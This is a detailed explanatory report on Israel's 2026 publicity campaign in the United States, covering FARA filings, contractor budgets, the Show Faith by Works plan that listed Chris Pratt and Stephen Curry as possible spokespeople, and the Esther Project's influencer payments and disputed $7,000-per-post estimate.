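# Celebrity and influencer outreach in Israel's 2026 US image campaign

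## The campaign and the July 2026 report

Israel's government is running a publicity campaign in the United States to win back Americans who have turned against the country. It includes advertising, text messages, outreach to churches, free trips to Israel and payments to influencers, and American contractors carry out much of the work. The Wall Street Journal published an investigation of the campaign on 18 July 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of it, Israel had paid US firms at least $50 million and hired at least six of them, and at least three dozen people had newly registered as its agents. The Journal's article also mentioned the actor Chris Pratt and the basketball player Stephen Curry, and according to some summaries, the campaign had "approached" both men.

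The Journal's narrower finding was that Show Faith by Works, a contractor Israel hired to reach evangelical Christians, had filed a plan with the US Justice Department that gave Pratt and Curry as examples of ideal spokespeople. The plan proposed contacting influential people. Pratt's representative told the newspaper that nobody had ever contacted him, according to the Israeli news site Ynet, and Curry's representative did not reply. The contractor's founder, Chad Schnitger, wrote that the group had "since gone in a different direction" and had moved most of the budget to a travelling museum. No filing or news account has yet shown that anyone approached either man. Other people did take money or trips from Israel or its contractors.

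### Falling support, rising budgets

According to the Pew Research Center's *Negative views of Israel, Netanyahu continue to rise among Americans*, 60% of US adults held an unfavourable view of Israel in March 2026, up from 53% a year earlier and 42% in 2022. Eight in ten Democrats and 57% of Republicans under 50 held this view. Israeli officials have aimed much of the new spending at young conservatives and evangelicals. In a June 2025 procurement document, the Foreign Ministry called it "vital for Israel" that Donald Trump's "America First" and MAGA movement take a pro-Israel stance. The document is one of many in *The Eighth Front*, a long study of the campaign by the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank openly critical of it.

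Poll results vary with the question asked. Alper and Silver (2026), in *Americans’ views of Israelis have grown increasingly negative*, report that in a larger Pew survey in May, 42% of Americans viewed the Israeli people unfavourably and 62% viewed the Israeli government unfavourably. White evangelical Protestants were the only religious group in which a majority, 57%, still had a favourable view of the government. Support among evangelicals also differs considerably by age. The Quincy Institute cites a Marquette University survey from December 2025 in which 70% of evangelicals over 60 supported Israel, against 39% of those aged 18 to 29.

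The Israeli government has responded by spending more on *hasbara*, the Hebrew word for its public diplomacy. Press reports put the 2026 budget anywhere from $700 million to $750 million, but the differences come from rounding and exchange rates. The budget is 2.35 billion shekels, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Smotrich, Sa'ar approve NIS 2.35 billion in hasbara budget*. The New Arab's *Israel to quadruple hasbara spend in bid to salvage international reputation* gives $729 million, which implies about 3.2 shekels to the dollar, while the Quincy Institute's $750 million implies a slightly stronger shekel. Exchange rates also help explain why some outlets wrote that the budget had quadrupled and others that it had quintupled. It is about 4.3 times the original 2025 allocation in shekels and nearly five times in dollars.

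That budget covers the whole world, so it is a poor measure of spending aimed at Americans. The Quincy Institute counts just over $100 million in Israeli spending on influence in the United States since 2023. One of its researchers, Nick Cleveland-Stout, told the Journal that Israel was on track to spend more in 2026 than any other country. Both claims cover only spending that contractors disclose to the US government. Most of the recent money is in one contract worth more than $45 million, under which the former Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale produces websites and AI-written text messages. Outreach to celebrities and influencers costs far less. Show Faith by Works had a budget of about $3.2 million for all its church work, including celebrities, and the largest known scheme for paying influencers was capped at $900,000.

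### Project 545

The expansion began with a coalition deal in late 2024, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu brought the politician Gideon Sa'ar and his New Hope party back into the government. The Jerusalem Post reported that the deal led to an extra $150 million for public diplomacy, more than 20 times the usual allotment. The sum was 545 million shekels, and the programme it funded became known as Project 545. In The Times of Israel's *Massive public diplomacy budget boost approved for Foreign Ministry*, Sa'ar, by then foreign minister, argued that "public opinion in democratic countries influences elected officials," so Israel needed a campaign aimed at the public as well as one aimed at leaders.

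Sa'ar's ministry put its chief of staff, Eran Shayovich, in charge. According to the Quincy Institute, his team spent six weeks meeting about 800 people and another seven weeks testing ideas. The people they met included national security analysts, a lifestyle influencer, a fashion model and a comedian, which suggests that the ministry was considering popular figures as messengers from the start.

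The Times of Israel's *Israel just quintupled its PR budget to $730 million* reports that about $50 million of the 2025 money went to social media advertising around the world and roughly $40 million to bringing foreign delegations to Israel, including lawmakers, pastors and influencers. The ministry also set up a "media war room" to follow 250 news outlets. Later in the year the government added 150 million shekels, with 90 million for campaigns and 60 million for delegations, according to Eichner's *Government approves 150 million shekels for Foreign Ministry's public diplomacy*. In December 2025, Shayovich listed a budget increase of about 30% among the project's achievements. He also conceded that nine months had been too short to change public opinion fundamentally.

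### How the money reaches American firms

Much of the American work passes through a chain of intermediaries. The Foreign Ministry decides what it wants. LaPam, Israel's Government Advertising Agency, buys publicity for ministries, and for this campaign it uses Havas, a French advertising group. Havas's German and American units sign agreements with firms in the United States, and those firms often hire subcontractors.

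The Quincy Institute reports that Havas has subcontracted seven firms for Israel since 2024. It also cites a tally by the newspaper Haaretz of more than $100 million in Israeli payments to Havas since 2018. Havas's early work for Israel promoted tourism. An anonymous Havas employee told the institute that Israel "needed a middleman like Havas" because of its network of creative agencies and media contacts. The employee guessed that Havas's German unit does so much of the work because German opinion is friendlier to Israel.

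The filings of Piro, a small New York media company, which The Jerusalem Post reviewed in August 2026, show nearly every link in the chain of payment. Piro registered as working for Havas Media Germany on behalf of LaPam, and it named Shayovich as one of two Israeli officials it deals with. Its first work order, part of an agreement dated 30 April 2026, was for a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot", including $400,000 for video production. A second order in July added $100,000 for "fact-based" content, this time expressly for the Foreign Ministry. Two days after the date of that order, a digital strategist named Hai Tran registered as Piro's subcontractor for a flat fee of $50,000. Money from a ministry in Jerusalem can thus pass through a government agency, a German company and a New York company before it reaches the person doing the work.

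Other contractors had narrower jobs. Targeted Communications, also hired through Havas, pitches stories and guests to news networks, and recorded 27 contacts with Fox News in September 2025. Genesis 21 Consulting took on content and "influencer outreach" in August 2025. SKDK, a public affairs firm close to the Democratic Party, signed a $600,000 deal in April 2025 that included a "bot-based program" to amplify pro-Israel posts. SKDK dropped the contract a day after the news outlet Sludge reported on the bots, and told Politico it had only done media relations.

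The Foreign Ministry paid $700,000 directly to Eagles' Wings, an evangelical ministry in New York State, for music festivals, advocacy events and trips to Israel by Christian influencers. The Quincy Institute found the contract in Israeli records. Eagles' Wings has not registered in the United States.

### What contractors must disclose

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 US law, requires people to register with the Justice Department when they do political or publicity work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign government or other foreign client. This includes trying to sway the American public on policy or on a foreign government's interests, even without lobbying officials. Piro described its activities as communications that may be "intended to influence the US public". Working through an intermediary such as Havas does not remove the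 duty to register, though the law allows exemptions. Registering is lawful and routine, and a "registered foreign agent" is usually a lobbyist or a marketing firm. The label does not imply spying.

Sympathy for a foreign country does not trigger FARA without a link to a foreign client. AIPAC, the best-known pro-Israel lobby group in Washington, says it does not register because it "takes no direction from any foreign government or individual" and gets its funding from Americans. The FARA totals for Israel therefore exclude its spending.

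A firm that registers has to file several kinds of document. Exhibit AB identifies the foreign client and attaches the contract, proposal or correspondence, which shows what the firm promised to do. Individual staff and subcontractors file a short-form registration giving their role and pay, as Tran did. Every six months, the firm must also submit a supplemental statement of the money it received and spent and the work it did. Payments to smaller companies, including those that influencers own, tend to appear in these statements.

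FARA also requires a conspicuous notice on "informational materials", meaning anything an agent distributes to the public for the foreign client. The notice must name the agent and the client and state that more information is on file with the Justice Department. The agent must also send the department a copy of the materials within 48 hours. The Hanover Institute's *Do AIPAC-Backed Members of Congress Vote Differently on Israel Aid?* (2026) is a typical example. Piro distributes the institute's work for LaPam, and the department's FARA unit stamped this paper on 7 August, the day it came out. It looks like a think-tank report, with a research question and voting records. How far the same duties apply to an influencer's post is disputed.

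These forms are the main evidence about the campaign, partly because the people running it say little. The Foreign Ministry did not answer interview requests from the Journal or from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, the news service whose budget analysis The Times of Israel published. Each form comes from the contractor itself, and wilfully making a false statement in one is a crime.

These files still need careful reading. An Exhibit AB records plans, which can change. Show Faith by Works planned to use geofencing, which sends advertisements to phones that have entered a marked area, on people attending church, but later dropped the idea. A contract's value can also exceed the amount paid. SKDK received $150,000 of its $600,000, and The Jerusalem Post cautions that Piro's papers do not prove that the full $1 million was paid. The files may name a company but not the people it pays. Bridges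 Partners, which ran the $900,000 influencer scheme, has not publicly named the people it was to pay. Where a payment to an influencer's company does appear, the entry may give only a phrase such as "strategic marketing promotion", without linking it to a particular post. Unregistered groups such as Eagles' Wings do not appear in these files.

### The case for the campaign

Israel's allies argue that the country has to answer the influence campaigns of Iran and the pro-Palestinian movement. Calcalist's *Israel’s new influence campaign brings AI into the battle for American opinion* reports this argument along with the critics' reply that an effort of this size, using these tools, raises questions about foreign influence in American politics whatever the other side is doing. Sa'ar told a parliamentary committee that Iran and its proxies had moved from military pressure to an attempted "political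 siege", and that Israel should invest in its image as it does in aircraft and interceptors, according to All Israel News' *Israeli FM Sa’ar*. After the Journal's article appeared, an opinion writer in The Jerusalem Post agreed that Israel was "right to spend serious money" on the fight.

Netanyahu told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in May 2026 that the loss of American support "correlates almost 100% with the geometric rise of social media". He blamed bot farms controlled by foreign governments and false accounts of the war in Gaza. Polling only partly supports this explanation. Pew found that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the Israeli government fell from 51% in 2019 to 43% in 2022, while TikTok was growing quickly, and rose to 62% only after the war had begun. Social media may well have exposed younger Americans to the war, so the two explanations are hard to separate,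 but the timing suggests that the war was the larger cause.

Israel Bachar, the consul general in Los Angeles, favours more advertising, trips and influencer work, but attributes the shift mostly to "sociological changes in America that have nothing to do with us". Shibley Telhami, a political scientist who advised Washington on its own image problem during the Iraq War, thinks such campaigns help "on the margins" at best. A day before the Journal's article, Eichner (2026) concluded in *Inside Israel’s costly US influence operation* that the effort in the US had failed to improve Israel's image.

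Netanyahu's diagnosis explains why influencers matter so much to his government. "We have to fight back. How do we fight back? Our influencers," he told a meeting in the United States in September 2025, as quoted by The Forward. Sa'ar's ministry has since gained a dedicated public diplomacy unit, and a proposal described by Israel National News would let it employ bloggers and influencers directly.

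## Chris Pratt, Stephen Curry and the list of celebrity spokespeople

The names of Chris Pratt and Stephen Curry became public through a slide presentation by Show Faith by Works, the contractor Israel hired to reach churchgoers. The firm attached the presentation to its Exhibit AB, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) received on 27 September 2025. The same file contains budget sheets, a proposed staff list, an invoice and a list of several hundred megachurches. These documents describe in fair detail what the firm hoped to do with celebrities, but they include no letter, offer or contract addressed to any of them.

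### The firm and its plan

Chad Schnitger founded Show Faith by Works in July 2025, according to Ynet, so the firm was about two months old when it registered. By 25 August he had invoiced Havas, which was paying the firm, for the first of ten instalments. The agreement with the Foreign Ministry dates from 18 September, and the first payment, $325,881, arrived the same day. Schnitger named Eran Shayovich, the head of Project 545, as his Israeli contact. The staff sheet included $150,000 for a project manager. *Israel wants to hire Chris Pratt and Steph Curry*, an article in the Quincy Institute's online magazine Responsible Statecraft, describes that sum as Schnitger's own pay for a six-month contract.

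The firm asked for $3,258,961. Nearly half, $1,549,000, was for staff, and another $685,000 was for online advertising and a website. Equipment, printing and travel came to $424,961, and payroll administration to $50,000. The remaining $550,000 was for "specialist purchasing", which covered celebrities and a travelling exhibition about the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Schnitger also listed $835,000 of extras in case more money became available, including a second exhibition trailer for $400,000.

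The firm estimated its audience at 3.9 million churchgoers and Christian college students in California, Arizona, Nevada and Colorado. It counted 303 megachurches, 219 of them in California, then added about 33,000 smaller evangelical churches at a flat 75 people each and about 123,500 students. It assumed that 60% of the audience lived in or near big cities, and that 5% to 10% of that group would attend an event, join a programme or sign a pledge card. Its target was therefore roughly 117,000 to 234,000 people, at a cost of $13.89 to $27.78 each. Responsible Statecraft's article applies the 5% to 10% to the whole audience, which makes the firm's ambitions look larger than they were. All of these figures are rough guesses, and the estimate for smaller churches makes up well over half of the 3.9 million.

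Schnitger's presentation gave "low American Evangelical Christian approval of the Nation of Israel" as one reason for the campaign. This was an odd description of evangelicals as a whole, since Responsible Statecraft cites a July 2025 Pew poll in which 72% of white evangelical Protestants had a favourable opinion of Israel. But the same article cites a 2021 poll by the Barna Group, a Christian research firm, in which support among evangelicals aged 18 to 29 had fallen from 75% to 34%. Famous athletes and actors, if they could help at all, were most likely to help with this younger group.

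The messages came in two lists. The first, headed "Pro-Israel", covered the country's place in the Bible, its history, its treatment of Christians and its alliance with the United States. The second, headed "Anti-Palestinian State", included the claims that Palestinian goals are "not land-focused, but genocidal" and that "Palestinians elect Hamas's leadership". Responsible Statecraft points out that Gaza last held an election in 2006 and that only a fraction of its current population ever voted for Hamas. One of the campaign's stated goals was to link "the Palestinian population with extremist factions". The presentation has no separate script for celebrities, so it is unclear whether spokespeople would have had to argue against a Palestinian state or only praise the Holy Land.

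### Who was on the slide

The slide, titled "Possible Christian Celebrity Spokespeople", has ten entries. Five are actors or athletes: Pratt, the actor Jon Voight, Curry, the baseball pitcher Clayton Kershaw and Tim Tebow, who played professional football and minor-league baseball. Three are pastors with national followings: Rick Warren, Greg Laurie and Mark Driscoll. The last two are categories rather than named people: "Additional Big name Pastors" and "Young Female Christian College Athletes and influencers".

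The slide describes each person in a few words and doesn't explain why they were chosen. They have their religion in common. Pratt is described as a "Christian Actor" and Curry as a "Christian Basketball Player". There is no sign that the firm had looked into what any of them thought about Israel, and it could list them without their consent, so being on the list is not evidence of a person's views.

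For a small firm trying to get into churches, the pastors were a more practical choice than the film stars, whom it had no obvious way of reaching. Warren founded Saddleback Church and Laurie leads Harvest Christian Fellowship, and both churches are on the firm's list of Californian megachurches. Laurie's church is in Riverside, where the firm planned to have its headquarters. The presentation also proposed sending the travelling team to Laurie's Harvest event at Angel Stadium in Anaheim on 3 October.

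Schnitger's staff sheet divided the work between two people. A "Specialist Purchasing Coordinator", paid $50,000, would work with "top-tier Hollywood talent" to book Christian celebrities and athletes "to deliver pro-israel Messaging", and would also use Hollywood connections to build the exhibition trailer. A "VIP Coordinator and Op-Ed Influencer", paid $75,000, would contact well-known pastors and evangelical influencers, encourage them to write opinion pieces, and ask for access to their churches and colleges. The sheet lists "Possibly Rick Warren Ally" for this job. The organisation chart has no name for the Hollywood post. It also places social media influencers under that coordinator, as part of a proposal to pay for favourable posts, similar to the campaign Bridges Partners later ran.

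The specialist budget has a separate line for "Christian Endorsements and events with Christian Atheletes / Celebrities". The prices are on a different page of the PDF and have to be matched to the items by row order. Matched this way, the line comes to $350,000, listed between $175,000 for the trailer and $25,000 for T-shirts and other giveaways. The three sums add up to the stated $550,000. The plan therefore allotted about 11% of the whole budget to endorsements and events, twice as much as to the trailer.

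The file lists no fee for any named person and does not divide the $350,000 between endorsements and events, or between celebrities and pastors. The sum would have been small for the most famous people on the slide, since Curry's basketball salary alone is tens of millions of dollars a year. Schnitger may have hoped that some of them would appear out of conviction, or not yet asked what they would charge.

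### A plan or a commitment

Schnitger has described the presentation as an early planning document, and the filing gives some support for this. A supplier form in the same bundle has payments starting on 15 August 2025, which suggests that he drafted at least part of the package more than a month before he filed it. In the exhibit's section for the firm's own description of the work, he mentioned a mobile museum, online advertising, teams visiting pastors and "possibly even Christian social media influencers", but not celebrities. He added that some of the work was "still undecided and fluid".

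Israel began paying on the basis of the presentation, whose budget included a line for celebrities. On the form, Schnitger ticked the box for having no formal written contract with the ministry, only an exchange of correspondence. In that case a registrant has to attach the correspondence and any proposal that the two sides adopted in it. His first invoice to Havas also refers to the proposal "for more detailed budget information". (The invoice mentions an attached contract as well, which is inconsistent with the box he ticked.) It is not known whether anyone in the ministry had asked for celebrities or had even read the slide.

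The firm has never replaced the document. As of August 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's list of the firm's filings had a single Exhibit AB and no amendment. The version available to the public that summer was still the September 2025 plan, with every name in it.

### What the people on the list have said

Schnitger gave the earliest and broadest answer. In autumn 2025 he told Responsible Statecraft by email that the firm had not contacted any of the celebrities in the presentation. He described "a variety of options that were discussed but nothing set in stone". He said the plan had changed since he first pitched it, but did not reply when the magazine asked how. His denial applies only up to the day he wrote it, and he had an obvious interest in playing down the list.

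The magazine also asked whether anyone had offered the work to Voight, who was then 86. His publicist, Siri Garber, replied, "Not that I know of." Her answer makes an offer through his normal representatives unlikely, though someone could have approached Voight directly. Asked whether he would consider such a request, she wrote, "No idea." Garber was sympathetic to the idea of a campaign and thought Israel should pick people who appeal to millennials and to Generation Alpha, today's children and young teenagers.

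Pratt's and Curry's representatives were not part of the story until The Wall Street Journal contacted them in July 2026. The denial by Pratt's representative, which Ynet relayed, is the strongest evidence about anyone on the list because it comes from the celebrity's side, agrees with what Schnitger had said about nine months earlier, and covers the period in between. Curry's representative did not reply, but may have had many reasons for this, and the silence is not evidence of contact.

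| Name on the slide | Description on the slide | Known reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Pratt | Christian actor | Representative, July 2026: never contacted |
| Jon Voight | Christian actor | Publicist, autumn 2025: not aware of any offer |
| Stephen Curry | Christian basketball player | Representative did not respond, July 2026 |
| Tim Tebow | Christian football and baseball player | None known |
| Clayton Kershaw | Christian baseball player | None known |
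| Rick Warren | Retired megachurch pastor "with influence" | None known |
| Greg Laurie | Megachurch pastor and leader of the Harvest Crusades | None known |
| Mark Driscoll | Megachurch pastor | None known |

Schnitger's 2025 denial is the only direct statement about Curry or the five men at the bottom of the table. His later remark to the Journal about a change of direction implies that he had given up on celebrity endorsements, but it is not quite a second denial. Someone at the firm could in principle have called one of the pastors in the winter of 2025, without success, and all of these statements would still be true.

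### How "possible" became "approached"

Press accounts have used stronger wording than the slide. Responsible Statecraft said in its headline that Israel wanted "to hire" Pratt and Curry. The headline had some basis, since Israel was paying for a plan that included celebrities, but a contractor wrote the list, and nothing in the filing connects the ministry with the choice of names. The article itself was more careful, calling the men "potential" spokespeople and printing Schnitger's denial.

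Some summaries of the Journal's investigation in July 2026 said the campaign had approached both Chris Pratt and Stephen Curry. Ynet's article reports only that the group "planned to approach influential people", and gives the two men as examples. The subheading above that passage refers to "the Steph Curry connection", so a reader who only skimmed the subheadings could have thought Curry was involved.

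The Jerusalem Post also wrote only that the group "intended to reach out" to big names such as Pratt or Curry, and it reported Schnitger's change of direction. But it left out the replies from the two men's representatives, including the one from Pratt's side denying any contact.

It is fair to say from the filing that the firm intended to book celebrities, since it had set aside money and designed a job for that purpose. Nothing published so far shows that it approached any of them.

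The summaries also cut the list down to its two most famous names, which changes the impression of what the firm was trying to do. Most of the plan was about getting into churches, and the celebrities were an expensive addition. Three of the eight people named were pastors, and the person who was to court pastors would have earned 50 percent more than the person who was to court Hollywood.

### Where the money went

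Show Faith by Works' *Supplemental Statement* (2026), filed on 1 May, covers the six months to 31 March 2026. The firm received $2,313,791.50 in that time, about 71% of its original budget. It reported spending $3,333,191.86, but the appendix lists every payment twice and the firm added up both copies. Counted once, the payments total $1,666,595.93.

No one from the celebrity slide is among the recipients, and no payment has a label such as endorsement, appearance or sponsorship. The firm also answered "no" when asked whether it had given away anything of value other than money. The closest possible link is an $80 admission fee to a "Calvary Chapel" in March. The slide calls Laurie the de facto leader of the Calvary Chapel movement, which has many churches, but an entry fee is not a payment to him.

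Some of the entries don't show who ultimately received the money. The firm paid much of its staff through a company called Graystone Public Affairs, and it charged nearly $50,000 to credit cards without listing the purchases. A $10,000 entry appears to be for a contractor named National Media Agency, but it doesn't describe the work. One of these entries could include a fee to a lesser-known athlete or influencer. A large fee to a film star is much less likely, because none of these entries exceeds $39,000.

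The firm also had to list its contacts. It listed seven, all emails answering questions from news organisations, including Christianity Today and the Houston Chronicle. The list includes no pastors or churches, even though contacting them was the firm's main job. The firm evidently took a narrow view of what counted as a contact, so the absence of Pratt and Curry from this part of the form is weak evidence that it didn't approach them.

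The registrations are somewhat better evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice lists nine people who had filed short forms for work with the firm by August 2026. They include Schnitger, several regional organisers, a writer and a designer, but nobody from the slide is listed. None of the four who joined after September 2025 had a title similar to the Hollywood coordinator's.

#### The museum

The builder of the exhibition trailer received more than anyone else outside the payroll. Payments to Griggs Home Service and Kevin Griggs came to about $353,000, twice the $175,000 in the plan. The first payment was $11,000 on 8 October, less than two weeks after the firm registered. The two largest were $75,000 on 2 December and $190,000 on 12 December. The accounts are therefore consistent with Schnitger's statement to the Journal that the budget had gone mainly into a mobile museum. They also show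 that the change of direction was well under way more than seven months before he announced it.

The overspending on the trailer would have used up about half of the $350,000 for endorsements. It is impossible to tell whether Schnitger moved money between the two items, because the firm has not filed a revised budget. The switch would have been easy, since both items were in the same "specialist" category and had the same coordinator.

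Schnitger originally planned a "10/7 Experience", a custom trailer by Hollywood set designers that would visit a different church every Sunday and a different college every weekday. Inside, visitors would put on virtual-reality headsets and watch a wall-length screen. A tent outside would recreate scenes from the Nova music festival, where Hamas killed hundreds of people on 7 October. The exhibit would also show footage of Israeli soldiers explaining "the difficulty of fighting bad guys in hostile territory with civilians". The firm bought several small subscriptions from Oculus, the virtual-reality brand, in January 2026, so it probably still planned to use headsets then.

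By February the museum had a public name and a different emphasis. The Western Journal, a conservative news site, quoted a report by the Christian outlet WORLD that a nonprofit called Hear From Us had just launched and would take the museum to churches and campuses in five states. It described the nonprofit's aims as promoting travel to Israel and encouraging Christian support for the country. The fifth state was Texas, which Schnitger had listed as optional. The Western Journal also wrote that Hear From Us was a registered foreign agent, but the filings are in the name of Show Faith by Works, and Hear From Us is the brand on the material.

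#### A Bible teacher instead of a film star

The campaign did acquire a public face, Matt Davis, though he is not famous. Show Faith by Works' *An Eight-Week Journey into God's Land* (2026), a Bible study course under the Hear From Us brand, introduces him as "Our Host and Bible Teacher" and invites readers to watch a welcome video. The firm filed a sample edition on 9 March. Davis had joined the firm as a messaging consultant in December and registered under FARA the same month.

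Show Faith by Works paid Davis $112,641 between January and March, more than it paid any other named individual and about a third of the plan's endorsement budget. The entries call him only a "contractor", so the money may include production costs as well as his fee. Davis was not on the celebrity slide, and nothing in the filings suggests that he has a large following. Justin Kowalski, a pastor named elsewhere in the plan, received $7,500 for podcast consulting. Schnitger had listed him as a possible writer of short lessons for church services.

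The firm also spent about $50,700 on what it called an "Israel tour", through a company named Uncharted Adventures. It did not report who travelled or why. Fuel and hotel payments in Israel date from mid-January, and the firm bought about $11,500 of equipment from a camera shop in the weeks before. Most likely, a team went to film material for the course or the museum.

On 15 June, Show Faith by Works (2026) filed postcards that pair Israeli landscapes with Bible verses. One shows the Judean Desert, with its map coordinates and a line from Deuteronomy: "You have lacked nothing." Another shows the Sea of Galilee. The postcards are very different from the presentation's talking points about Hamas and genocide, but they and the Bible course are only part of the campaign, and the museum may be more political. The desert postcard and the course both carry the notice that FARA requires, which names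 the firm and the Israeli Foreign Ministry. The notice is in ordinary small print, next to a brand name that does not mention Israel.

#### The advertisements that followed churchgoers

Geofencing was the most controversial part of the plan and, at $450,000, the largest item in its advertising budget. The firm proposed to geofence every major church in the four states during worship, and every Christian college. It would track attendees and "continue to target with ads" after they went home. Another $100,000 would pay to do the same at the firm's own exhibitions and at other Christian events. Schnitger expected about 47 million ad views over a year and called it the largest campaign of its kind in American history.

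He later dropped the idea, and the accounts are consistent with that. Show Faith by Works reported no payment to an advertising network through the end of March 2026. In the form's section on how it distributed material, it ticked "Pamphlets or other publications" and left "Advertising campaigns" and social media blank. It also seems not to have mailed information packs to more than 5,000 churches, another big item, since the accounts contain no large bill for printing or postage.

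News outlets kept reporting the geofencing plan after it was dropped, much as they did the celebrity list. In February 2026, The Western Journal wrote that the "geofencing campaign" would take the form of a mobile museum, although the museum is a trailer parked at churches and has nothing to do with tracking phones. In July, The Jerusalem Post again described the plan to reach around 4 million people through geofencing. It correctly called this a plan and added that the firm had since decided to spend the money on a mobile museum.

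#### In the churches

There is little evidence of how churches have received the project. The clearest case involves a mobile exhibition called "The Israel Experience", which may or may not be Schnitger's. Israel Bachar, the consul general in Los Angeles, launched it in June 2026. In Ynet's *Inside Israel's push into US megachurches*, he calls it the "flagship project" of his term and says it should go beyond the big cities, to the people "who vote and have influence".

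The launch took place at Lancaster Baptist Church in California. All Israel News' *The 'Israel Experience' mobile exhibition brings biblical history, Israel's story* reproduces Bachar's post about it, which mentions several hundred church members and their pastor, Paul Chappell. That is a friendly reception, but the account is the organiser's own and covers one evening at a church that had agreed to host him.

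Several details match Show Faith by Works. The firm planned to work with an Israeli consulate, the Los Angeles consulate covers all four of its original states, and its list of megachurches includes Lancaster Baptist, with an attendance of 6,000. The timing also fits, as the firm had paid for most of its trailer by January. No available filing confirms that the two exhibitions are the same, and the consulate could have commissioned its own. Bachar, who appeared with the local pastor at Lancaster, told the site that he was fighting "extreme Christian voices like Tucker Carlson and Candace Owens".

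## The Esther Project and its paid influencers

The Esther Project was an Israeli government programme to pay American social media influencers for posts. Bridges Partners, a company founded in June 2025, was to run it until that November with 14 to 18 influencers and a budget of up to $900,000. The programme became known mainly for the supposed price of a single post, $7,000. Journalists calculated that figure from a budget, and one of their assumptions could make it at least 14 times too high. The influencers remain unnamed, and the known recipients of the company's money are consultants, marketers and a law firm.

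### The company

Uri Steinberg and Yair Levi, two Israeli consultants, each own half of Bridges Partners. The company's Justice Department filing (Bridges Partners, 2025) includes a Delaware certificate of formation dated 3 June 2025 and an operating agreement that gives the formation date as 4 June. The agreement is a template with several blanks, including the date of signing, the company's tax status and the name of any manager. Steinberg dated his signature on one page 26 October, a month after the department had received the filing. He and Levi seem to have set up the company in a hurry and for this contract, since its invoices to Havas also start in June. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) notes that Bridges Partners, Show Faith by Works and Brad Parscale's Clock Tower X, three American firms working for Israel through Havas,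 had all formed that summer.

Steinberg knew American evangelicals well. According to The American Conservative's *Israel Pays Evangelicals with Trump Ties to Create Pro-Israel Content*, he spent a decade at Israel's tourism ministry and worked with evangelical groups as its commissioner for North America from 2014 to 2018. He is also a director of CityServe Israel, a branch of a California-based Christian charity. He has described his consulting as connecting Israeli and American organisations, "primarily with the faith-based community". Levi appears to be an Orthodox musician and former army captain of the same name who is pictured with Steinberg on Facebook.

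In his FARA *Short Form Registration Statement*, Steinberg (2025) wrote that he would "assist with promoting cultural interchange" between Israel and the United States. He gave the same answer where the form asks for a detailed account of any political activity, though the phrase is broad enough to describe nonpolitical cultural events. Press accounts of the contract mention no talking points, so it is hard to know how political the posts were meant to be. But the client was the foreign ministry of a country at war, and it was paying for several other campaigns at the time to win back American opinion.

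The name caused some confusion because the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, had announced a "Project Esther" in October 2024. Heritage calls it a plan against antisemitism, and critics say it treats opponents of Israel as part of a terrorist support network. A Heritage spokesperson told Responsible Statecraft that there was "no connection" between the two projects, and no evidence of one has come out. Both names presumably refer to the biblical queen who saved the Jews of Persia.

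### The plan and the payment schedule

The contract covered June to November 2025, and the influencers were to start posting in July. They would use Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and Threads, according to Middle East Eye, a London-based news site. *Inside Israel's 'Esther Project'* (2025), from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA), gives the most detailed schedule: Bridges Partners planned to take on three to six influencers at a time, and later to match them with "Israeli content partners" and work with American marketing agencies.

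Bridges Partners was to get $60,000 at the start for recruiting influencers and developing the concept, then $140,000 while the first five or six influencers began posting. After that, Havas would pay up to $250,000 a month for influencer fees, production and agency costs. A final $50,000 was for closing the campaign and reporting on it. The three fixed sums total $250,000, which leaves $650,000 under the $900,000 cap, enough for just over two and a half months at the full monthly rate.

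Bridges Partners registered on 26 September. JTA reported that the firm's papers showed it had received nearly $200,000, and the payments for the first two stages total $200,000. The programme may therefore still have been in its development stage, with at most five or six influencers, when the contract had only two months left. Alternatively, Havas may have been slow to pay. Nobody has published evidence that the group ever reached 14 influencers.

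### Where the $7,000 comes from

The figure first appeared on 30 September 2025 in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel is paying influencers $7,000 per post*. The magazine started from the $900,000 in Bridges Partners' invoices to Havas. It subtracted legal fees, bank charges, marketing and other project costs up to 16 September, and estimated that $552,946 was left for the influencers between June and September. It understood that the group was expected to produce 75 to 90 posts in that time. Dividing by 90 gives $6,144 a post, and dividing by 75 gives $7,373. (The magazine dropped the cents, so its own figures are a dollar lower.)

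The article's wording was more cautious than its headline. It said influencers were "likely" earning around $7,000 a post, and noted that the invoices covered "payments for influencers and production" without separating the two. No published account of the contract mentions an agreed rate per post.

The calculation counts all of the $552,946 as payments to influencers, but some of it, perhaps a lot, would have gone to production. Piro's storytelling pilot, which had the same total budget, set aside $400,000 for video. If the same share went to production here, the estimate would fall to between $3,400 and $4,100.

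The owners also expected to earn money. Steinberg wrote that his compensation would be set "after all project expenses have been paid", so at least part of any money left over was for him, and presumably for Levi.

It is also unclear how the magazine got from $900,000 to $552,946, because it did not publish its calculation. The difference, $347,054, is far more than Bridges Partners had received by then. Unless the firm was spending well ahead of its income, the magazine must have subtracted something besides bills already paid, perhaps instalments due after September.

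The number of posts matters much more than any of this. The range of 75 to 90 equals three months of 25 to 30 posts, so the magazine evidently took 25 to 30 as the monthly total for the whole group. But JTA read the same filing and reported that each influencer was to post roughly 25 to 30 times a month. On that reading, 14 to 18 people would have produced well over a thousand posts in three months, at an average price of a few hundred dollars per post.

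| Money and period | Who makes 25 to 30 posts a month | Total posts | Average per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| $552,946, three months (Responsible Statecraft) | The whole group | 75–90 | $6,144–$7,373 |
| $900,000, five months | The whole group | 125–150 | $6,000–$7,200 |
| $552,946, three months | Each of 5 or 6 influencers | 375–540 | $1,024–$1,475 |
| $552,946, three months | Each of 14 to 18 influencers | 1,050–1,620 | $341–$527 |

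Middle East Eye wrote that the firm would recruit 14 to 18 influencers "to post between 25 and 30" times a month, which could mean 25 to 30 posts from the whole group or from each influencer. If the group shared the posts, each person would have made only one or two a month, which is little work for the money but normal for sponsored content. If each influencer made 25 to 30, that would be almost one a day on top of their usual material, which is a lot, though short videos and reposts might have counted.

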